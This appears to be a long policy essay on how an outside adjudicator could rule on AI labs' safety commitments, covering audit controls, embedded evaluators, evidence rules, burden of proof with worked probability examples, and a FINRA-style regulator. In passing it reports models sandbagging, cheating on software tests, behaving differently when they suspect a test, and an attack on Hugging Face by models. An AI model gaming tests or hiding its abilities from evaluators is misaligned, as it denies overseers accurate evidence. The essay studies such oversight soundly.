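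Reviews may do some good before anyone files a complaint. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. But staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and a mistaken review can damage a company's reputation or give false comfort. Reviews may also cost too much for a small lab, since some costs stay the same however narrow the review is.

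### Turning one sentence into a checklist

A control is a specific thing that a reviewer can check, such as a report that must exist by a certain date. Homewood and colleagues also discuss a method in which the reviewer divides the framework into processes and grades how mature each one is. These grades help a board judge how reliable the company is in general, but controls suit disputes better because an adjudicator has to establish what happened on 5 February, which the grades don't show.

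The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint centres on a sentence that required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A reviewer could turn that requirement into six controls.

| Control | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI defines "large-scale" before staff start using the model | A dated definition, in users, agents or computing power |
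| OpenAI tracks every internal use of the model and its size | Access and usage logs |
| The Safety Advisory Group decides the model's cybersecurity level before use reaches that size | Minutes of the decision |
| OpenAI completes a Safeguards Report on misalignment before use reaches that size | The report and its approval date |
| Each safeguard has a measure and a pass mark, chosen before testing | The test plan and the results |
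| The safeguards run on every large internal use | Configuration records, and a sample of logs compared with the alerts they raised |

OpenAI would probably have failed the fourth control, and the first would have forced it to produce the definition that its framework lacks.

This checklist follows the critics' reading of the disputed wording, because it does not cover whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI would put that question first and exempt a model without such autonomy from the other checks. Because writing the checklist means interpreting the rule, the parties should agree on it, or have the adjudicator set it, before the review begins.

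A lab can also satisfy a checklist with a Safeguards Report that is correctly dated but badly reasoned. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The last two controls offer some protection because they call for test results and live logs. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the ones the company picked.

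### How much to trust a finding

A reviewer who completes every check may still have relied on documents that the lab selected. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions that rely heavily on information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
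| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of company-wide risks | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An adjudicator therefore cannot yet get an audit that rules out deception by the lab. A finding of no breach is also weaker at AAL-1 than at higher levels, because it may mean only that the company's own documents contain no evidence of one. The evaluator should state the level next to each finding.

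Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those stop being true, which can happen within days of a change to a model or the software around it. In a dispute about past events, an expert who tests today's model learns little about the one people were using in February, and can test that earlier model only if the lab kept a copy.

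### The evaluators who moved in

Evaluators gained deeper access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run in those two months, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report.

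In September, after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. It also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds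 that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and that the company compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four agreements, which the company presents as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Two of the evaluators published detailed terms of their own. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

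| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | On-site staff, each approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems covered | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors | At first, selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected alignment tests |
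| Right to publish | Yes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe the limits | May say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | May explain how redactions and refused statements affect its conclusions | Will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect on its conclusions |

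METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, though its terms are narrower than those with Anthropic. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

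Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz fairly compares this to contract work, so Goodfire would be of little use to an adjudicator as an independent witness about OpenAI.

Anthropic's announced terms would serve an adjudicator better, mainly because METR can see much more and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information. But the redaction clause can change from one assessment to the next. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after that announcement, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information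 that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That table is valuable because it shows readers what kind of evidence is missing, but they still cannot test the conclusion. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. When evidence is that ambiguous, even an honest evaluator's summary is a poor substitute for letting a second expert read the evidence itself.

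Critics of OpenAI's arrangement object mostly to the limits on evaluators' access. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but these agreements fall short of what Altman pledged.

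### What may Apollo examine?

Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the "full scope" of Apollo's work. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

The public descriptions partly support both sides. Apollo announced that its team would assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", which is hard to reconcile with assessing only one part of one model's training. But the same sentence ends "with scoped rules of access". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first of two stages, without saying how many or who would select them. OpenAI may have been describing the first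 stage and Meinke the whole pilot, although Meinke's words were "full scope".

The scope determines which questions Apollo can answer. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, and its pilot with OpenAI covers four:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
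- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Records from one part of one training run are relevant to the first claim, but only for the model trained in that run. They cannot show what models did during internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo is right about the scope, its reports will have to list much of the original plan as questions it could not assess.

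Nobody outside Apollo and OpenAI could settle this. Someone would have to read the scoping documents and compare what Apollo requested with what OpenAI supplied. That is much less work than measuring a model's autonomy, but no outsider had the documents or the authority to demand them. Under Transluce's agreement, such a complaint goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which sits under the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may well be fair-minded, but it belongs to one of the parties to the dispute.

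### Rules of evidence

An adjudicator would need the power to make a lab keep records and hand them over, a way to read secrets without publishing them, direct access to witnesses, and a way to respond when anyone refuses to cooperate.

The duty to keep records should begin when a commitment first applies to a model, since by the time someone complains the lab may have deleted the evidence. For a dispute about training, Apollo Research names what an examiner would look at:

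- checkpoints saved partway through training
- transcripts of what the model did in training
- the tasks and reward signals
- the datasets used for fine-tuning
- how the developer responded to warning signs

In case a release is disputed, the lab should also keep the exact model and filters in use on the day of the release, so that a second expert can repeat the first one's tests. Records on this scale are expensive to store, so the duty to keep them needs a time limit, extended while a complaint is pending. To prevent backdating, the lab could give the adjudicator a cryptographic fingerprint of each important record on the day it creates the record. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents, but the adjudicator could use it to detect any later change.

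The adjudicator must be able to get records without the lab's consent. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In a dispute, the complainant or the evaluator should name the record they want and the question it bears on, and the adjudicator should decide whether the lab has to produce it.

Labs have reason to worry that outside reviewers could expose their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. They propose safeguards including document rooms, escorts, separate permissions for each reviewer, and a log of every file a reviewer opens.

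Under such conditions, the adjudicator and one expert for each side could read the unredacted evidence, once the experts had signed confidentiality agreements. The public would get the ruling, the reasons and a description of anything withheld. The lab could ask for redactions in categories fixed beforehand, as Anthropic's October terms provide, but the adjudicator would decide whether a passage belonged in one. The process should not include a blanket ban on publishing results about internal-only models, like the one in Transluce's agreement. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and such a ban would have kept findings about it out of any public ruling.

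The lab should see the findings before publication so that it can correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but when a report is late or missing, there is nothing that needs protecting, and a delay would only give the lab time to write it. METR (2026) found a good way to keep corrections honest when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It published its original review next to the updated one, with an appendix listing the differences.

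Getting evidence from employees is the hardest part of establishing the facts. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Attestation guards against errors in an engineer's casual remarks and commits the company to a statement. In a dispute, however, the rule would let the accused lab decide which of its employees' statements count. An adjudicator should be able to take signed statements directly from staff, in private if they ask, and let the lab respond to their substance without learning who made them.

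Witnesses also need protection from their employer. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and its policy recognises their right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. Labs would have to extend the same protection to people who testify before a private adjudicator, which is not a government agency. The protection should also cover former staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. NPR does not link the dismissals to that work, but an adjudicator would want to hear from people with Korbak's knowledge even after they had left the lab.

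A lab may still refuse to share evidence. At present, an evaluator can respond only by making the refusal public, as Apollo and Transluce are free to do. Courts and arbitrators can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. If the adjudicator asked OpenAI for the dated record of its loss-of-control tier for Astra, offered to read it in a closed room, and got nothing, it could find that OpenAI never reviewed the tier.

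The inference has to be narrow, or complainants would ask for everything and count each refusal as a win. It should apply only when the request named a particular record, the lab had or should have kept it, and the adjudicator had offered a secure way to show it. It should also support only findings that the record itself could have supported. A missing tier review supports a finding that OpenAI skipped a step it had promised to take, but not a finding about whether Astra is likely to escape anyone's control.

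## Setting the burden and standard of proof

Even with all of a lab's test results, an adjudicator may be unable to tell whether a model crossed a capability threshold. Tests record what the model did on certain tasks under certain conditions, but a threshold usually concerns what people could do with the model outside the lab. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and advise any new standards body to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

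The adjudicator has to rule even if the evidence is inconclusive. It therefore needs a standard of proof, which sets how probable a claim must be before the adjudicator accepts it, and a burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. It should fix both before anyone sees the results, because either one can decide the case.

### What a test score leaves open

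Many test suites contain too few tasks at the level that matters. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes half the time. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a framework had set a threshold at 24 hours, that result would have been compatible with a ruling that the model had crossed it or a ruling that it had not.

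The usual error bars can also understate the uncertainty in a small test's results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests whose true answers they knew, and found that the standard method usually makes the bars too narrow. When a model passes or fails every task, the bars shrink to zero, even though its true success rate is still uncertain.

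A lab can also understate a model's ability, most simply by stopping the test too early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) its agents could process on each hacking task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. This horizon uses an 80% success rate, so it is not comparable with METR's. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the test ends, an adjudicator should treat it as a lower bound.

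Some models recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling robots in simulation, reports that, on hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The gap does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, since the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but it did the dangerous pour anyway.

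Other evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. For a capability threshold, the worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no instance of it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that a developer that has documented a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use must narrow its safety claims accordingly. An evaluator could then report only that the model failed the tasks in a test it may have recognised.

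The tasks may also be a poor stand-in for the harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models with the safety filters off completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

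We can infer little from the laboratory result about today's models, which are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Even for the older models, the effect is uncertain because so few people finished. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Early stopping and sandbagging make a model look weaker than it is, while computer-based tasks can make it look more dangerous than it is. An adjudicator therefore cannot correct for these problems by adding a fixed safety margin to every score.

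Even with perfect tests, the parties could disagree about how to score them. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model. eWeek (2026) reported that the time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Adding more tasks would not close that gap, so a framework has to define in advance what counts as a success.

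### From the cost of errors to a cut-off

Since the adjudicator will sometimes be wrong, it should consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model crossed the threshold. Let L be the harm from missing a crossing and F the harm from a false alarm, and assume that a correct ruling does no harm.

- A ruling of "crossed" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
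- A ruling of "not crossed" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × L.

"Crossed" is the cheaper ruling when (1 − p) × F is less than p × L. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + L), so the adjudicator should rule "crossed" when

p > F / (F + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard that courts use in most civil cases. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Requiring 95% certainty before an adjudicator declares a crossing means treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, and few people would defend that ratio for biological weapons.

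### Eight passes out of twenty

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on a certain kind of task, and the model passes 8 of 20. Its observed rate is 40%, but its true rate, meaning its rate over a very large number of such tasks, could be higher.

To find the probability that the true rate exceeds 50%, the adjudicator needs a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For pass-or-fail tasks, Bowyer and colleagues give the updated probabilities as a Beta distribution, a curve whose two parameters are one plus the number of passes and one plus the number of failures. Here the distribution is Beta(9, 13). The probability that the true rate exceeds 50% is the area under the curve above 50%, which equals the chance of getting eight or fewer heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, or about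 19%.

If the probability that the threshold was crossed is 19%, the ruling under "more likely than not" is "not crossed". If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10% and the ruling is "crossed". Even if the parties agreed on every fact about the test, someone would still have to choose between these two standards.

More tests or a different prior can change the result:

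| Evidence | Prior chance of a crossing | Chance after the test | "More likely than not" | 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 50% (uniform) | 19% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 8 of the next 20 as well (16 of 40) | 50% (uniform) | 11% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 8 of each of three sets of 20 (24 of 60) | 50% (uniform) | 6% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 13 of the next 20 (21 of 40) | 50% (uniform) | 62% | Crossed | Crossed |
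| 8 of 20 | 20% | 6% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 8 of 20 | 90% | 68% | Crossed | Crossed |

The last two rows change only the overall chance of a crossing before the test. Within each range, above and below 50%, all rates remain equally likely.

If a lab's model really is below the threshold, the lab can often avoid the stricter ruling by running more tests, which makes the estimate more precise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number lasting eight hours or more, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

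The prior is harder to settle, because each side will propose one that suits it. A critic might point to an earlier model that nearly reached the threshold, and the lab to the same model's failures in practice. But the adjudicator doesn't need an exact figure. With 8 passes out of 20, the adjudicator would rule "crossed" under the 10% cut-off for any prior above about 32%, but under "more likely than not" only for a prior above about 81%. If both sides' priors fall between those figures, choosing one over the other doesn't change the ruling under either standard.

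These calculations assume that the eight passes reflect what the model can do. If the lab stopped the model too early, and it would have passed 11 of the same 20 tasks with a larger budget, the probability rises from 19% to 67%. The formula accounts for the small number of tasks but not for a badly run test, so the adjudicator should settle disputes about how the lab ran the test before calculating the probability.

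### Who has to prove what

If a critic must prove that the model probably crossed the threshold, the critic loses when the model passes 8 of 20 tasks. If the lab must instead show that the probability of a crossing is below 10%, the lab loses on the same evidence. It would have won with 7 passes, which leave a probability of 9.5%. A ruling that depends on a single task is uncomfortable under any standard, and the remedy is a larger test.

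The burden also affects how much evidence exists by the time of the dispute. The lab controls access to the model and the test data, so usually only the lab can run another hundred tasks. A lab that has tested very little wins by default if the critic carries the burden, but if the lab carries it, too little testing counts against it. For example, with a uniform prior and the same 40% pass rate, a test of 5 tasks leaves a 34% chance that the model is over the threshold, and a test of 100 leaves about 2%.

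There is a practical case for requiring the critic to present some evidence first. Otherwise, a competitor could force a lab to defend every release just by making an accusation. The evidence could be a public benchmark score, an incident, or a comparison with an earlier model. After that, the lab should have to rule out that its model crossed the threshold. If reviewers instead deferred to the lab's own determination unless it was clearly wrong, as video reviewers in some sports defer to the official on the field, the critic would bear nearly the whole burden.

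A safety framework can also set the burden of proof. In a court case under SB 53, California's attorney general would ordinarily have to prove a violation, because the party that sues carries the burden. But if the lab's framework requires safeguards whenever the lab has not ruled out that a model crossed a threshold, the attorney general would not have to prove that the model crossed it, only that the lab released the model without the safeguards and had not ruled out a crossing.

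### Anthropic could not rule it out

Anthropic had a rule of that kind in 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if models reached certain thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below ...". In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

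Part of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25% (± 13 points), and the group that also had the model scored 63% (± 13 points). The ratio was 2.53, and Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

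The measured ratio was on the safe side of the lower line. But if both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Two long virology tasks also supported caution. The model scored 0.83 on one, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of a crossing, and 0.72 on the other, in the zone that called for more testing. But everyone in the trial made critical errors, and Anthropic itself calls writing a plan a much weaker proxy for carrying it out.

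A critic who had to prove from that trial that the model had crossed the threshold would have failed, since 2.53 is only about half of 5. Because the burden was on Anthropic, the same uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, under the lower standard, so a lab can meet such a burden when a model is far enough below the threshold.

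The case is a limited precedent for an outside adjudicator because Anthropic designed the trial, set the thresholds and decided what "sufficiently close" meant. It never gave a probability of crossing them, and another company could have treated 2.53 as a pass. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion, which they could have checked against a numerical cut-off if there had been one.

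Anthropic has since moved away from this approach in its policy but kept some of it in practice. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the rewritten policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still applied additional safeguards in biology.

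The evidence for that judgment included ratings from three chemistry experts. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold but objected that the finding relied too heavily on a few people. All three ratings suggest that the threshold was not crossed, but when qualified judges disagree that much about one model, a lab with the burden of proof should have to consult more of them.

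### What a false alarm costs

The main argument against putting the burden on labs is that false alarms do harm. Filters block some legitimate work and use extra computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model, will block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". A lab's accounts don't show the harm to a researcher who cannot get help with a vaccine. A lab could also lose its position during a long delay, and if its rivals are less careful, the public may be no safer.

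These costs belong in F, and they differ so much between safeguards that one cut-off cannot suit every threshold. Suppose the 10% cut-off is right for a filter. If the required response were instead a halt to development that cost ten times as much as the filter, and the cost of a miss stayed the same, the cut-off would rise to 10 / (10 + 9), or about 53%. A framework could therefore require filters on fairly weak evidence and a halt only on strong evidence.

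Labs can also make false alarms less harmful. Anthropic began preparing its stronger safeguards before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 would need them, and in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) it reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. If a ruling lasts only until better evidence arrives, a mistaken one inconveniences the lab for a few months. An adjudicator should therefore let labs reopen a "crossed" ruling when they have better evidence.

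L is the additional harm to expect from leaving the safeguard out when the model has crossed the threshold. It is very hard to estimate, but it is finite, because most crossings would not end in catastrophe and other defences might stop some attempts to cause one. Treating L as practically infinite because a catastrophe would be so bad would set the cut-off at zero, and every model would count as over every threshold. The ratio of L to F is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, so the lab should not choose it, and the adjudicator should not make up a new one for each case.

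A 19% chance of a crossing can justify a filter, but it would be a poor reason to fine a company or announce that it broke its commitment. Before imposing a penalty, the adjudicator should ask whether the lab followed the rule given the evidence it had, or should have gathered, at the time. If the framework required safeguards above a 10% probability, the complainant should have to show that the lab more likely than not had evidence putting the probability above 10% and went ahead without the safeguards. This ordinary standard of proof keeps the lab from being punished on a guess, while the low cut-off for safeguards still protects the public.

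### Proving a negative

Labs can also object that nobody can prove what a model is unable to do. A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompt or too small a budget. To argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a lab gives it harder and harder tasks until it fails some. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter (2025), METR's policy director, warned that such tasks were becoming difficult to make as models improved. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company was relying more on trends, which it called noisy, and on staff reports, which it called "inherently subjective".

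A cut-off of 10% does not require absolute proof, which would be impossible. The framework can also define beforehand what evidence would be enough by specifying the number of tasks, who writes them, the size of the budget, and a check that the score has stopped rising. AISI is working on that check under the name "minimum informative budgets". A lab that completed the agreed tests and scored below the cut-off would have met its burden, even if someone later found a better prompt.

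A lab that cannot meet the burden of proof can still comply by applying the safeguard. Painter expected safety arguments to shift from what models cannot do to how well developers control them. This approach is already workable for biological weapons, because the filters exist and the lab can release the model with them.

A 10% cut-off works less well for automated research. METR and Anthropic could not be sure which side of the automated-research threshold the company was on, so a 10% cut-off would probably have treated it as crossed. Anthropic cannot add a filter to its own research programme, and the available responses range from logging all development work, which is a light burden, to delaying the next model, which is an extremely heavy one. The framework should therefore require the lighter measures when the probability of a crossing is low and require delay only when it is higher,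 so that a lab that admits it is unsure does not have to stop work at once.

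## Securities-market self-regulation as a model

A burden and a standard of proof are of little use unless someone has the authority to apply them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO) funded by brokerage firms. It writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It investigates brokers, tries them before its own panels and can bar them from the industry. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body for AI, but with no government agency supervising it.

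### How a brokers' club became a regulator

Twenty-four New York brokers agreed in May 1792 to favour one another over outsiders and to charge every customer a commission of at least 0.25%. The New York Stock Exchange grew out of that agreement as a private club. Members traded on each other's word, so they had good reason to expel anyone who failed to pay. They had much less reason to protect customers, and the fixed commissions lasted until 1975.

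After the crash of 1929, Congress left the exchanges in charge of disciplining their members, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC to oversee them and required them to register with it. In 1938 Congress extended the arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the industry to take the lead while the government held its enforcement powers in reserve.

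Congress made the threat more credible in 1975, when it gave the SEC power to review and rewrite almost every rule a self-regulatory organization adopts. Since 1983 nearly every firm that trades securities with the public has had to belong to the NASD or its successor, FINRA, so a broker who dislikes FINRA's rulings cannot resign and carry on trading.

### What FINRA can do

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes two ways FINRA changes their rules. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A larger change needs SEC approval after public comment, a process that often takes a few months.

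Under Rule 8210, FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony from any member, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. An evaluator at OpenAI has no comparable power, since OpenAI can refuse the evaluator's requests. Thomas notes that people FINRA investigates lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which lets a witness refuse to give the government self-incriminating answers. In this respect, FINRA's power is harsher than a government investigator's.

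FINRA can fine, suspend, or permanently bar a firm or broker, and can order them to repay customers. In 2023 it brought about 450 new disciplinary actions and imposed about $89 million in fines, which fell to about $59 million in 2024. Its largest fine ever was $57 million, imposed on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Most cases end in a settlement rather than a full hearing, and a separate office or members of FINRA's appeals council must accept the settlement.

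### From a hotel receipt to the appeals court

The case of John Saad went through every stage, several of them more than once. Saad was a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta. In July 2006 a business trip to Memphis fell through, and he checked into an Atlanta hotel instead. He then claimed the cost of the Memphis trip, using forged airline and hotel receipts. He also expensed a mobile phone he had bought for somebody else. His employer found out and fired him, and he gave misleading answers to the regulator's investigators.

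FINRA's enforcement lawyers can file charges only with permission from the Office of Disciplinary Affairs, another FINRA department, which takes no part in investigations. The enforcement lawyers filed their complaint against Saad in 2007. At a hearing, they must prove that the charges are more likely than not to be true.

| Year | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A hearing panel: a hearing officer (a lawyer on FINRA's staff, separate from enforcement) and two people from the industry | Barred Saad from the industry |
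| 2009 | The National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's appeals body, which has up to 15 members, more of them from outside the industry than inside | Upheld the bar |
| 2010 | The SEC, whose commissioners the president appoints | Upheld the bar |
| 2013 | Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | Sent the case back because the SEC had ignored possible mitigating factors |
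| 2015 | The National Adjudicatory Council, then the SEC | Upheld the bar again |
| 2017 | The D.C. Circuit | Sent back the question whether the bar was a punishment or a protection for the public |
| 2019 | The SEC | Upheld the bar |
| 2020 | The D.C. Circuit | Upheld the bar |

Either side can appeal from the panel to the Council, which can increase or reduce the sanction. Only the accused can then appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel a sanction but not increase it. The courts accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and mostly examine its reasoning and the law.

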